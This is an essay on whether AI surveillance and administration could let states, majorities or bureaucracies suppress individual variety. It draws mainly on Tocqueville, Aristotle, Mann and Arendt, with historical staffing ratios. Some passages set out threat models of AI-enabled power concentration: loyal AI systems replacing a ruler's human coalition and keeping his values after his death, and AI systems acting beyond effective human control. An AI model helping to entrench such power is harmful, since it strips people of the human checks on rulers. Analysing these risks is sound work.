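# AI-enabled concentration of power and the loss of individual freedom

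## The question and the terms it needs

AI-enabled concentration of power is the prospect that artificial intelligence will let a person, a group or a government control much more of other people's lives than earlier technology allowed. Much recent writing on it is about coups, or about companies that become more powerful than governments. Long before computers, political thinkers worried that an authority with enough information and staff could make individuals alike in what they believe, how they live and how they speak.

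The question is whether a state or another collective that uses AI to watch and administer people could suppress the differences between them in ways that no single ruler could. By 1840, the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville had observed in *Democracy in America* that the tyranny of the Roman emperors fell heavily on a few people and passed over the rest. An emperor could kill any subject, but he had no way to know what most of them said at dinner. A modern office with access to phones and messages can know this. It is less frightening than an emperor because it can't kill anyone, but it may be at least as dangerous to someone who merely wants to live differently from the neighbours.

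### Tyranny, despotism and bureaucracy

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle sorted governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit. One person, a few or the many may govern for the common good, and each form has a perversion in which the rulers govern for themselves. Tyranny, the perversion of kingship, is a monarchy that serves only the monarch. Aristotle also described it as the rule of a master over a political society. The word "despotism" keeps that sense, since it comes from *despotes*, the Greek word for the master of a household and its slaves.

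Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French jurist, classified one-person rule by whether the ruler follows the law, not by whose interest he serves. In *Of Laws Directly Derived from the Nature of Government*, the second book of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he held that one person rules in both a monarchy and a despotic government, but a monarch governs by fixed and established laws while a despot "directs everything by his own will and caprice". A ruler who ignores the law but governs in his subjects' interest is therefore a despot by Montesquieu's test, though Aristotle would not call him a tyrant. In *On violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) took a different test from the tradition, which defines tyranny as government that does not have to answer to anyone for what it does.

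None of these definitions covers how much of a person's life the government is involved in. That is why Tocqueville thought the old words "despotism" and "tyranny" did not fit the danger he foresaw in democracies, which was mild, detailed and uniform rule by a state that manages people's lives for them. He called it "administrative despotism".

Bureaucracy is a way of carrying out decisions. The standard account is *Bureaucracy*, by the German sociologist Max Weber (1921). In his account, each office has fixed duties and strict limits on how it can compel people. Higher offices supervise lower ones, and a person who objects to a decision can appeal to a higher office. Trained, full-time officials work from written files and apply general rules. When one official leaves, another usually takes over the same duties. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, call this an ideal type,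 a simplified model against which to compare real administrations.

Weber found bureaucracy in churches, political parties and private companies as well as in states. He also thought it was the exception in history. In the empires of the ancient Orient, the Mongol conquests and many feudal states, rulers carried out their most important measures through personal trustees, companions and court servants, whose powers were loosely defined and granted only for the case at hand.

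Bureaucracy, as Weber defines it, is close to the opposite of Montesquieu's despotism. A despot decides each case as he pleases, while a modern office may regulate matters only through general rules and may not grant favours case by case. But Arendt called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody", because in an intricate system of bureaus no one can be held responsible. By her test it is the most tyrannical form of government, since there is no one left who could even be asked for an explanation.

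### Who holds power, and how much of it

*Automatic Authorities* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, offers a way to compare the power of an emperor with that of an office. At minimum, one party has power over another when it can get the other to do something they would not otherwise do. Lazar measures this power by its degree (how much the holder can do to a person), its scope (how much of the person's life the holder can affect) and its concentration (how many people are under the same holder). The emperor's power was extreme in degree but, for most subjects, narrow in scope. The office has far less power over any one person's survival, but it may affect the income, housing, schooling and travel of that person and millions of others.

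The holder of power may be one ruler, like Montesquieu's despot, or a ruling group, such as a junta or the leadership of a party. It may also be a majority, and Arendt observed that majority rule without legal limits can suffocate dissent without violence. Or it may be an organisation of offices, which Arendt calls rule by Nobody. Collective power is power over a person that belongs to a majority, a party, public opinion or an organisation of offices, and not to one identifiable ruler. A ruling party clearly counts, but three generals who run a country together are a borderline case.

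Actual governments combine these holders of power. Arendt pointed out that even a tyrant who rules against everyone needs helpers, and Tocqueville thought that a people could elect the government that kept it in tutelage. If a program only applies rules that its makers wrote, the makers hold the power. But Lazar thinks that a system may itself hold power if it learns its own behaviour and works at a speed and scale beyond anyone's effective control. Such a system's power would look much like rule by nobody to the people it affects.

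Recent work on AI has mostly focused on one ruler or a small group. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define such concentration as a scenario in which AI lets "a single actor or small group of actors" severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that others can no longer contest or reverse. A tyrannical majority falls outside that definition, and a civil service in which no one is really in charge fits it badly. The question about collectives therefore needs its own argument, and terms that distinguish what a state is permitted to do from what it is able to do.

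### Despotic and infrastructural power

That vocabulary comes from the sociologist Michael Mann. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is what a ruling elite may do without routinely bargaining with groups outside the state. Mann's example is the Red Queen (strictly, Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts), who can shout "off with his head" and have it done if the victim is at hand. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. This capacity was weak in most historical states, so people out of the ruler's sight were fairly safe. Modern states can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850. They can also store and recall information about everyone, and enforce a decision almost anywhere within the day.

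A state can have much or little of each power, which gives four types. The names are Mann's, and the examples follow his discussion.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: a medieval European kingdom | Bureaucratic: Britain in the Second World War |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: the Roman Empire | Authoritarian: the Soviet Union |

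Medieval kings governed largely through magnates, clerics and towns that controlled their own resources. Mann estimates that in the twelfth century even the strongest European state took in less than 2% of national product. Rome had its own governing agents but could do little in the provinces without help from other powerful groups. In a democracy such as Britain, groups outside the state largely control the politicians, whose decisions take effect throughout the country. The Soviet elite had much of an emperor's freedom to act, and a state apparatus that its rivals could not evade.

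Mann suspected that authoritarian states give up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably made this trade, and neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he was right, a government cannot simply add one kind of power to the other.

Over the long run infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has risen and fallen without a trend. But as states become able to do more, they make more binding rules, and Mann thought this makes despotic power over individuals, and perhaps over marginal groups, more likely. In his account, capitalist democracies are weak against dominant groups but strong against individuals. People with unusual beliefs or habits are usually among those exposed to this power.

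Mann also denied that the techniques of infrastructural power belong to states. Writing began in Mesopotamia as a tool of temple storehouses and state scribes, but simpler scripts later spread among traders and village priests, and the states lost control of it. *Mann, war, and cyberspace*, a later article on the United States, argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime, but also gives firms and civil society groups channels to contest what the state does. So although AI increases infrastructural power, that alone does not determine whom the power will serve.

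Mann and Arendt disagree about bureaucratic power. For Mann, a bureaucracy is highly capable but cannot set its own goals. Its officials may refuse someone a benefit or even citizenship, but they have little power to change the fundamental rules of society. Arendt treats bureaucracy as a form of rule in its own right. The disagreement is partly one of perspective, since an office that could never rewrite the constitution may still govern most of an applicant's life.

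### The argument in five premises

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. By late 2026 they can work alone or in large teams, reading records and messages and checking each one against a rule. This matters for surveillance because, as Lazar notes, surveillance by hand is labour-intensive and expensive, while automated surveillance is neither. AI can also be used to administer people, and Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes it as already pervading many parts of democratic government, largely without the public's notice or consent.

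The argument that such systems could give collectives an unprecedented hold over individuals has five premises:

1. Single rulers left most of private life alone chiefly because they lacked information and administrators, ruled subjects very unlike one another, and needed agents who could refuse.
2. Collective power reaches further into people's lives than the power of one ruler.
3. AI weakens the limits that remain.
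4. The holders of such power would press people to be alike.
5. Error, succession, flight and law would not stop them.

The claim about single rulers is historical, and it depends heavily on the word "chiefly". If emperors and kings did not want to regulate what their subjects ate, then more clerks and better records would have changed little, and removing such administrative obstacles today would matter less than it seems. The comparison between collective power and one-man rule is also historical, but it requires deciding what "further" means. Lazar's scope is the natural measure, because few collectives could exceed an emperor in the degree of harm he could inflict on a chosen victim.

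How far AI can do the work of informers, clerks and soldiers is a technical question. In her essay *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) thought that only robot soldiers, by removing "the human factor completely", could free a ruler from the need for human support. *Extreme power concentration*, by 80,000 Hours, extends this idea to staff of every kind. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and its directors needed those people to think the work was good or at least acceptable. Someone with an AI workforce would not need to persuade a human staff. *Extreme power concentration* also lists forces that work against concentration of power, including wide access to capable models and easier direct democracy.

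AI might even weaken the state. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, see two opposite risks from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. One is a "despotic Leviathan", a state with overwhelming powers of surveillance and control. The other is an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy as private actors gain the same capabilities. Only the despotic outcome supports the premise. Cosmos Institute's *Greatness and the Machine*, an essay closer to Tocqueville, argues that AI could bring about the descent he feared in a fraction of the time, person by person as well as across a whole society.

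The premise that power-holders would press people to be alike concerns motives, and it covers two cases. A government may set out to suppress a faith or a dialect. Or it may have no such aim but find similar people easier to administer, and so make them more alike through the forms and categories it uses. Tocqueville's guardians mean well, but their small, uniform rules still constrain original minds. In both cases the loss would be in individual variety, the range of beliefs, ways of living and ways of speaking that people in a society actually have. Without this premise, the argument leads only to a government that could reduce this variety but chooses not to. Whether people under such a government are free depends on whether freedom means the absence of interference or the absence of a master.

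The last premise mixes all these kinds of claim. How well more data would protect rulers from error is largely a technical question. Whether heirs quarrel, subjects escape and courts hold firm is a historical question, but the premise also forecasts that AI will change the pattern. Stead and Hobbs support that forecast by arguing that loyal AI systems could replace the ruling coalition of generals and officials who might once have deposed a leader, and that the values in those systems could persist after the leader's death. Unlike the other checks, law can stop a power from growing in the first place. Error and succession mostly limit how long an existing power lasts, and many people would still have spent the best years of their lives under a regime that fell after thirty years.

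## Why a single ruler could not regulate everyone's life

### Tocqueville's three obstacles

Tocqueville opened his chapter on the despotism that democratic nations have to fear by claiming that no past sovereign, however absolute, had ever tried to run every part of a great empire through his own agents, or to hold all his subjects to the same detailed rules. He wrote that if one had thought of it, his lack of information, his crude administration, and the unequal conditions of his subjects would soon have stopped him.

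A ruler needs information and staff to regulate everyone's life. Inequality is a less obvious obstacle, which Tocqueville explained a chapter later when describing aristocratic societies. The king left part of the government to nobles. They owed their position to birth, so he could not dismiss them at will or make them all apply a rule in the same way. Ordinary people also had close ties to others who would defend them if the king attacked them. A ruler whose subjects are all equally weak and isolated meets much less resistance.

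Tocqueville's main example was the Roman emperors. When they were at the height of their power, the peoples they ruled still kept very different customs, most provinces had their own administration, and strong towns ran their own affairs. An emperor could take the property or the life of anyone he noticed, but "the details of social life and private occupations" were mostly beyond his control. Tocqueville therefore called the emperors' tyranny violent but limited in range.

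Five years earlier, Tocqueville had explained differently why rulers held back. *Democracy in America I* (1835) describes a time when European princes had almost unlimited legal authority but hardly used it. He attributed this partly to the privileges of nobles, courts and provinces, but gave at least as much weight to religion, honour, family pride, custom, public opinion and the prince's own benevolence. He wrote that princes had the right to do whatever they pleased, but "neither the means nor the desire".

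That phrase fits poorly with the first premise, which holds that single rulers left private life alone chiefly because they could not do more. Tocqueville thought they did not want to do more either. Even in the 1840 chapter, he wrote that the idea of regulating everyone had never occurred to anybody. If so, a shortage of clerks was not what stopped rulers from trying. He therefore supports only a weaker claim, that a ruler who wanted to regulate everyone would have failed.

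### How tyrants made up for what they could not see

A Greek tyrant usually ruled a city rather than an empire, so he could more easily find out what his subjects were doing. The fifth book of Aristotle's *Politics* lists the methods tyrants used, many of which Aristotle traced to Periander of Corinth and to the Persians. Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, sent eavesdroppers wherever people met, and the city also had female spies. Another method was to make everyone staying in the city appear in public and live at the tyrant's gates, where he could see them. Tyrants also gave wives power in their families and treated slaves leniently, hoping they would inform on their husbands and masters.

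Aristotle noticed that people who fear informers stop speaking their minds, so a few spies could silence many more people than they could listen to.

Other methods work even on people no spy is watching. The tyrant bans clubs, common meals and literary gatherings, because people who know one another come to trust one another. He stirs up quarrels between friends, and between the common people and the notables. He keeps his subjects poor and busy so they have no time to conspire. Aristotle thought the pyramids of Egypt and the temple of Olympian Zeus in Athens served this purpose, and he reported that Dionysius of Syracuse taxed his subjects so heavily that within five years they had handed over all their property.

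A ruler who can't find out which of his subjects are plotting can instead make it hard for any of them to plot. This control is crude, because it stops people from acting together but doesn't determine how they live. In Aristotle's summary, the tyrant wants subjects who are humble, distrust one another and are incapable of action. Such subjects don't have to be alike, and a tyrant who sets the people against the notables even benefits from the differences between them.

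Aristotle also described a gentler method, which he thought made a tyranny last longer. The tyrant acts like a king by accounting for public money, leaving punishment to the courts and not insulting people. Since his subjects don't hate him, he has less reason to fear them.

Xenophon's *Hiero* shows the same trade from the tyrant's side, in an imagined conversation between Hiero of Syracuse and the poet Simonides. Hiero complains that he fears crowds, being alone, and going without guards, but also fears the guards themselves, who could earn more by killing him than by years of service. He regards all his subjects as enemies, but he can't execute or imprison them all, since he would have nobody left to rule, and he even has to make use of people he fears. The dialogue is fiction, and the real Hiero may have been less afraid, but it makes it plausible that a tyrant would spend most of his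 limited attention on his own safety and have little left for the habits of harmless people.

### How many people each official had to watch

Roman emperors had much larger staffs than a Greek tyrant, but still few senior administrators for the number of people they ruled. Hopkins, in *Taxes and Trade in the Roman Empire*, found only about 150 senatorial and equestrian administrators (men of the two highest ranks) in the provinces in the second century AD. The empire had an estimated 50 to 60 million people, so there was one such administrator for every 350,000 to 400,000. Garnsey and Saller, in *Government without Bureaucracy in the Roman Empire*, also count the senior posts in Rome and Italy and put the total at around 350 in the decades around AD 200, or one for every 140,000 to 170,000 people.

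These counts leave out most of the people who did the work. Scheidel (2007), in *From the 'Great Convergence' to the 'First Great Divergence'*, notes that governors used thousands of borrowed soldiers as well as their own slaves and freedmen, and that the emperor's household had thousands more. Over 100,000 men sat on city councils. If councillors count as officials, the empire had about one official for every 700 people at its peak, when Scheidel estimates its population at 65 to 75 million. But a councillor was a leading man in his own town and had reasons to protect it from the government. Scheidel thinks such local elites often shielded resources from tax collectors, and they could presumably hide their neighbours' habits from the government too.

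By AD 400 the Roman state employed over 30,000 civilian officials. China under the Western Han dynasty, whose census in AD 2 counted 59.6 million people, had about four times as many. Garnsey and Saller estimate that China had perhaps twenty times as many functionaries per head as the earlier Roman Empire. Scheidel thinks the usual comparison exaggerates the gap, partly because both empires had only a few hundred senior posts.

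Figures for the Qing, China's last dynasty, also depend on who counts as an official. The Centre for Quantitative History, in *State Capacity, Institutions and Development*, gives about 13,000 formally appointed officials at any time between 1830 and 1911. According to Columbia University's account of Qing government, China had close to 400 million people by 1911, and one local magistrate's office could be responsible for up to 300,000 of them. But each magistrate had a staff. Liu (2020), in *Seeing like the Chinese imperial state*, looked at all local government employees in a sample of regions and found one or two per 1,000 people in the eighteenth century.

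The blog Live at the Witch Trials (2012) gives a rough figure of 90 civil servants per 1,000 people in modern France. A number that high has to include teachers and hospital staff, few of whom spend their day enforcing rules.

The table shows the workload these numbers imply. The last column shows how much time each person would get if every official did nothing but watch people for ten hours a day and divided that time equally among them.

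| State | Who counts as an official | People per official | Time for each person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman provinces, second century | About 150 senior administrators | 350,000–400,000 | A tenth of a second |
| Roman Empire, about 400 (if it had 60 million people) | 30,000 civilian officials | 2,000 | 18 seconds |
| Western Han China, AD 2 | About 120,000 civilian officials | 500 | 72 seconds |
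| Qing China, eighteenth century, sampled regions | All local government employees | 500–1,000 | 36–72 seconds |
| Qing China, 1911 | 13,000 officials with formal appointments | About 30,000 | About 1 second |
| France, about 2012 | All civil servants | 11 | 54 minutes |

Officials in even the best-staffed empire could have spent little more than a minute a day on each subject, and they also had to collect taxes and judge lawsuits. The French figure is almost an hour. The ratios are uncertain, but under any plausible correction an ancient emperor would still have had too few paid staff to follow each subject's daily life.

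Emperors had censuses and officials' reports, but these described districts rather than the lives of particular families. Alfani, Bolla and Scheidel note that both Rome and Han China held regular censuses, partly to learn how many taxpayers each area had and how much they could pay. Qing emperors also received secret palace memorials, which provincial governors and their subordinates sent straight to them under lock and key. According to Columbia University, these gave them more accurate reports of how policies were working than earlier dynasties had. From such sources an emperor could learn that a county was short of grain, but not what a particular family there taught its children.

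The Chinese case also helps to separate Tocqueville's obstacles. Qing officials were mostly chosen by examination rather than drawn from a hereditary nobility. The emperor moved them to a new post about every three years and barred them from serving in their home province or one next to it, so he had much less to fear from independent local lords than a medieval European king did. Columbia University nevertheless calls it very difficult, even impossible, to apply a policy uniformly throughout the empire, because the regions differed so much. *Political Geography of Empire* describes how the Yongzheng Emperor, who ruled from 1722 to 1735, worked out a formal system of priorities because he could not govern the whole realm in the same way. Beneath a superficial orthodoxy, Chinese rulers tolerated a wide range of local beliefs and customs. Even without powerful local nobles, distance, local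 differences and a shortage of staff kept the emperor from regulating everyone alike.

### Rulers who regulated belief and daily life anyway

In 249 the Roman emperor Decius ordered all inhabitants of the empire to sacrifice to the gods. His order is the clearest counterexample to Tocqueville's claim that no ruler had even attempted to impose uniformity. *The Decree of Decius and the Religion of Empire* (Rives, 1999) explains that earlier persecutions of Christians had been local, and Decius began the first that covered the whole empire.

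His method was to have commissions watch people pour a libation, burn incense or taste sacrificial meat, and then certify in writing that they had done so. More than forty of these certificates survive, mostly from Egypt, according to EBSCO's account of the persecution. One, *Papyrus Rylands 112a*, belonged to a woman. In it, two men, Aurelius Serenus and Aurelius Hermas, state that they saw her sacrifice, and Hermas's signature follows.

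An emperor with a few hundred senior officials could therefore make a demand of the whole population and check at least some people individually. But the check covered only one act on one occasion, and could not establish what people believed or how they worshipped the following week. Cyprian, the bishop of Carthage, directed his church from hiding. It is also hard to know how thorough the commissions were outside Egypt, because so few certificates survive from elsewhere.

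The later Christian emperors are a harder case for the premise, because belief did change under them. The historian Peter Heather, quoted on the blog akhipill, estimates that Christians were no more than 1 or 2% of the population when Constantine converted in the early fourth century. By the middle of the sixth century, most people in the empire were at least accepting baptism. Heather attributes much of this to how the state rewarded the rich. Landowners competed for offices and favours from the emperor, and those who kept to the old gods risked losing out to rivals who had converted.

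If Heather is right, a government can change what people profess without watching everyone. It can change what ambitious people have to profess, and others may follow. He admits that most recent scholars give the state little or no part in the conversion to Christianity. The conversion also took about two centuries and many emperors, so it was hardly one man's doing. Heather thinks it at most added some Christian elements to an established view of the world, which is a good deal less than making people think alike.

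The Chinese state of Qin regulated more of daily life. In the fourth and third centuries BC its rulers broke the power of the hereditary nobles, divided the territory into 31 uniform districts and sorted the whole population into 18 ranks. They imposed written criminal law and standard weights, measures and currency. They also put people into groups of five and ten, whose members had to watch one another and were liable for one another's offences. These reforms attacked all three of Tocqueville's obstacles, though Scheidel, who describes them, cautions that they may have worked imperfectly.

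The groups matter mainly because each member had at most nine other people, or nine other households, to watch. That is much closer to the modern French ratio than to the Han one, and the state did not have to pay the watchers, because they feared being punished themselves. The king had real authority, and Scheidel thinks the reforms concentrated power in his hands to an unprecedented degree, but the king relied on neighbours to police each other. When Qin conquered its rivals and tried to extend the system to all of China, resistance soon brought the regime down.

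Sparta also regulated its citizens closely, with state training for boys and common meals for men. Aristotle's tyrant forbids common meals and education, since they teach people to trust one another. Sparta could require them because its order did not depend on one man's safety. It had two kings at a time, and King Theopompus limited their power further by establishing the ephors, a board of magistrates. In a story Aristotle tells, Theopompus's wife asks whether he is ashamed to leave his sons less power than he inherited, and he answers that the power will last longer. The few thousand citizens enforced the Spartan way of life on one another, but it did not extend to the much larger population of helots who farmed their land.

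The Spanish Inquisition, which Ferdinand and Isabella established in 1478 with the pope's permission, relied on clergy and on denunciation. Priests read out lists of suspicious habits, such as putting on clean linen on Saturdays, which might mean a family still kept the Jewish sabbath. Neighbours, servants and relatives brought the accusations. The Inquisition could therefore police what people did in their kitchens and bedrooms, which no imperial governor could do, but it needed a church in every parish and a population that largely shared the inquisitors' idea of heresy, neither of which the monarchs could have created by decree.

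A ruler could order the regulation of everyone's life, as Decius and the kings of Qin did, but could not carry it out alone. Where regulation reached furthest into private life, the people watching already lived nearby. This fits the first premise fairly well. A ruler could therefore easily enforce only what neighbours and priests were willing to enforce, or what he could frighten them into enforcing.

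### Inability or indifference

These cases show that a few rulers regulated more than Tocqueville thought possible, but they don't explain why most never tried. Garnsey and Saller argue that the early Roman emperors wanted order and taxes, and had no wish to interfere much in their subjects' lives. They left most administration to self-governing cities and, where they could, kept previous rulers' tax practices, so Spaniards paid a lump sum while Sicilians handed over a tenth of their crops. On this view, the emperors' staff was small because their ambitions were small, and Tocqueville's obstacles explain little.

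Liu found that at the turn of the eighteenth century, the annual income of China's central treasury was four to five times what it had been in the late sixteenth century, partly because the government had cut local spending on staff. Even when its finances were better than ever before, the Qing government did not consider spending more on local administration, so a shortage of clerks cannot have been the only reason it did not manage people's lives.

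But a ruler who hires more clerks must also control them. In *The paradox of power*, Ma and Rubin (2017) ask why Qing China took less in tax than western European states, although its rulers were more absolute. In their model, the court could not order its collectors to levy high taxes without encouraging them to take too much from the peasants. If the same was true of other kinds of regulation, the emperor may have wanted to regulate more but held back because he knew his agents would abuse the power.

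How much control rulers wanted also depended on their circumstances. Qin reorganised its society during a long series of inconclusive wars against states of similar strength, when it needed as many soldiers and labourers as it could find. Scheidel argues that Rome governed more lightly partly because it lacked such rivals. After about 200 BC, Rome did not normally face a state that could mobilise as many men, so it could keep conquering without reorganising its own society so thoroughly. War seems to have made Qin's rulers want more control, and they then found the means to exercise it, using nothing more advanced than written registers and fear among neighbours.

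The word "chiefly" in the first premise is therefore too strong. Lack of staff and information explains why no single ruler could supervise the daily lives of millions of people in detail without relying on their neighbours to watch them, but not why most rulers never tried. For Rome at least, lack of interest is the better explanation. Cheaper surveillance would remove the limits of staff and information. The ancient evidence can't show whether it would also make rulers more interested in private life, because no ancient ruler had cheap surveillance.

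People whom the emperor ignored still could not live as they liked. A villager in Roman Egypt had a family, a landlord, priests and neighbours, all of whom knew more about him than any governor did and could make his life difficult. The emperors' limited reach helped Egyptians as a people to remain different from Gauls, but it did much less to help an individual Egyptian who wanted to be different from other Egyptians.

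## Rule by majorities, guardians and offices

A villager's neighbours in Roman Egypt could gossip about him or refuse to deal with him, but they didn't command soldiers or write laws. In a democracy, neighbours together also choose the government. Tocqueville and later writers worried that this would give a collective more control over individuals than any emperor had, and they described three ways it could happen. A majority can punish dissent through public opinion. An elected state can manage people's lives under small, uniform rules. A bureaucracy can decide people's cases without anyone answering for the decisions.

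### The majority

*Alexis de Tocqueville's Perspective from France* credits the phrase "tyranny of the majority" to John Adams, but Tocqueville made it famous. He worried partly about the law, asking in 1835 where Americans could turn if the majority wronged them. The legislature and the executive obeyed the majority, juries and soldiers came from its ranks, and in some states it even elected the judges. In Europe, he thought, a dissenter could usually find a protector. Under an absolute king, the people took his side, and in freer countries the king or the nobles might shelter him.

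Tocqueville thought the majority had even more power over opinion. A king could control what his subjects did but not what they wanted, and even the most absolute monarchs in Europe couldn't keep hostile ideas out of their own courts. He wrote that Americans argued freely until the majority made up its mind, and then both sides fell silent. An author who kept objecting did not risk being burned at the stake, but he lost any chance of a political career, people insulted him daily, and those who secretly agreed with him kept away. Eventually he gave in and stopped objecting.

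This kind of punishment needs no staff. Ancient emperors had far too few officials to follow each subject's daily life, but everyone has acquaintances who can withdraw their votes, business and company. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill called this social tyranny. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that its penalties are usually milder than a government's but leave "fewer means of escape" and reach much further into the details of life. Mill also denied that a people can't oppress itself. He argued that so-called self-government is the government "of each by all the rest", and that those who speak for the rest may only be the most active part of the population, or a group that has persuaded others to accept it as the majority.

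Mill thought majorities want people to be alike because most people feel that everyone should behave as they and their friends would like. Their own rules seem obviously right to them, so they see no need to give reasons. Tocqueville thought that democratic majorities also feel entitled to agreement, because their members believe that many people together know more than one person does and that the interests of the many come before those of the few. The French used to hold that the king could do no wrong, and blamed his advisers if he did. Americans took the same view of the majority. A dissenter might even come to agree with the majority. In a passage that Halikias (2025) quotes in *Tocqueville on Servants, Servitude, and Impersonal Domination*, Tocqueville wrote that the majority does not need to constrain such a person, because it convinces him.

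Tocqueville's silenced author is a type rather than a named person. Tocqueville also admitted that majorities in the America of his day did not often abuse their power, but he argued that American customs, not American law, restrained them.

He also noticed that majorities don't pay attention for long. Some religious reformers had persuaded the American public that prisons should reform criminals as well as punish them, and the states began to build new ones. Meanwhile, the public forgot the old prisons, which still held many people and grew steadily worse. A model penitentiary could stand next to a prison as bad as a medieval dungeon. European administrations did such work with less enthusiasm but kept at it. A national majority can react strongly to one scandal and overlook the next, though neighbours in a small town may remember for longer.

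On some questions there is no majority. Mill traced religious freedom to wars that no church had completely won. Each church saw that it could not become the majority, so it had to ask the others for permission to differ. Even then, he thought, people became tolerant mainly where many had stopped caring about religion.

### The elected guardian

Schleifer (1980), in *The Making of Tocqueville's Democracy in America*, studied Tocqueville's drafts and found that he feared four kinds of democratic despotism at different times: rule by an all-powerful legislature, one man, the majority and the administration. In 1835 he mostly feared the majority in America and a single ruler in France. By 1840 he feared the administration most.

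Tocqueville compared the state he feared to a parent who never wants the children to grow up. Such a state would provide for people's security and needs, manage their main concerns, direct their work and regulate what they inherit. It would seldom force them to do anything, but it would constantly stop them from doing things.

He thought that losing freedom in small matters was especially dangerous. Orders to do something momentous are rare, affect few people, and are easy to recognize as orders, while small rules affect everyone every day. Because no single rule is worth resisting, people gradually lose the habit of deciding things for themselves, which never happened to most subjects of the Roman emperors.

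People also accept the guardian because they elected it. Tocqueville thought they want both to be led and to stay free, and an elected guardian seems to offer both. Schleifer quotes a draft in which Tocqueville wrote that people rebel against having a man or a class as their guardian but are willing to let the state be one. Each citizen can imagine that he is obeying himself, so he has less reason to resist than a tyrant's subjects had.

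Tocqueville thought every central government "worships uniformity" because applying one rule to everyone saves officials from looking into the details of every case. Citizens want uniform rules too, because people who resemble their neighbours don't see why a rule that suits one person shouldn't suit all. In the Middle Ages, he noted, the law had given different rights and duties even to people in much the same circumstances. The more alike citizens become, the more any remaining privilege annoys them, and they would rather give a power to the state than leave it with a neighbour who is only their equal.

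But uniform rules don't necessarily make people uniform. A monk and a nightclub owner can pay tax under the same law without changing how they live. A rule pushes people to be alike only if it regulates how they live, or if it gives something valuable to those who fit its categories, such as a pension that only married couples can share. The officials' motive for wanting people to be alike also depends on how much work it takes to look into each case. If AI greatly reduces that work, they will have less reason to want uniformity for convenience. They might still want it for other reasons, and they would know much more about who was different.

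### Rule by nobody

Arendt cared more about whether anyone answers for what a government does than about who elects it. In the version of her essay on violence in The New York Review of Books, she wrote that a fully developed bureaucracy leaves nobody to argue with, bring a grievance to or put pressure on. People could petition a tyrant, flatter him, bribe his favourites or, as Xenophon's Hiero feared, kill him. But a clerk who applies a rule usually didn't make it, and if she resigns, her successor will apply the same one. Tocqueville made the same point in another draft, where he noted that the administrative machine can stay the same when the person who sets it in motion changes.

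Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) describes society as a kind of rule by nobody. The head of an ancient household ruled over people who were expected to share one interest and one opinion. As larger groups absorbed the family, their members kept this expectation, but there were now enough of them to enforce it without a head. Their countless rules of behaviour "normalize" people and discourage anything spontaneous or outstanding. On this account, people can become alike without anyone intending it, because each person expects the others to behave as usual.

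Arendt doubted the view, held by Tocqueville and many after him, that equality causes conformism, because Rousseau and the Romantics rebelled against the levelling demands of polite society before equality had taken hold in social life or politics. Her example covers only a few writers and high-society salons, but the villages of the ancient world also suggest that people of unequal rank can make one another conform.

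Arendt's argument from numbers is weaker. She held that people deviate less, and tolerate deviation less, as a population grows, because the laws of statistics work better for large populations. But these laws concern averages. If a habit varies between people with a standard deviation of σ, the average for a random group of n people varies by about σ/√n. In a group a hundred times larger, the average varies a tenth as much, but σ, which measures how much individuals differ, stays the same. An official can predict next year's marriages more accurately for a city than for a village even if the city's people are no more alike. Arendt also called statistical uniformity the political ideal of a society absorbed in routine, but that is a claim about what people want, which the mathematics neither supports nor refutes.

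### Whether a collective is worse than a tyrant

Together, these accounts suggest an argument that collective power is worse for the individual than rule by one person:

1. The people who obey a collective also enforce its rules, so it can watch everyone.
2. It leaves dissenters no rival power to protect them.
3. It changes what people think, whereas a tyrant can change only what they do.
4. People resist it less, because they feel that they are obeying themselves or can't find anyone to resist.
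5. It doesn't end when a ruler dies.

The claim that a collective can watch everyone has good historical support. In Qin China and in Spain under the Inquisition, neighbours saw what no official could have seen. But these neighbours served a monarch, so a single ruler can also benefit from this kind of watching.

Dissenters lose all protection only if the majority is united and controls every branch of government. Tocqueville thought a democracy could avoid this if its judges were independent and its legislature did not give in to every passion of the majority.

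The claim about thought conflicts with Tocqueville's own example. Some of the people who avoid the disgraced author still agree with him, so the majority has changed what they say but not what they think. Single rulers can also affect belief as well as outward behaviour. If the historian Peter Heather is right about the Christian emperors, their favours helped to change what most people in the Roman world professed and, eventually, some of what they believed.

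People probably resist less when they feel they are obeying themselves, but some of them are partly right to feel that way. A voter who helped choose a government, and gets something in return for her taxes, has more control over her life than a subject of Nero had. Offices outlast rulers, but majorities change their minds, and Tocqueville complained that laws lasted a shorter time in America than anywhere else in the world.

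The comparison also mixes two kinds of harm. Arendt held that power needs numbers and violence needs weapons, so the extreme form of power is all against one and the extreme form of violence is one against all. She agreed with Montesquieu that tyranny is the most violent and least powerful form of government. A collective is better at stopping people from living as they like, while a tyrant is better at killing them. A senator would therefore not have preferred Nero, but an unimportant eccentric might have, because he would never have heard of her.

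Some minorities suffered both kinds of harm from the majority. Most Black Americans in Tocqueville's day were slaves, and even in the free northern states they could not join the majority by conforming. The argument's assumption that dissenters can at least gain peace by conforming did not hold for them. Halikias cites the political theorist Christine Henderson, who argues that racial exclusion differs in kind from other exclusion because it marks people by colour and rests on the customs of the white majority.

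Philosophers disagree about whether power that no individual holds counts as domination. As Halikias explains, Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner think a person is free only if nobody above her can impose his wishes on her at will. Niko Kolodny holds that a person can be inferior only to another person, not to a collective or a force of nature. Iris Marion Young, by contrast, found domination in structures that keep people from taking part in decisions about their own lives.

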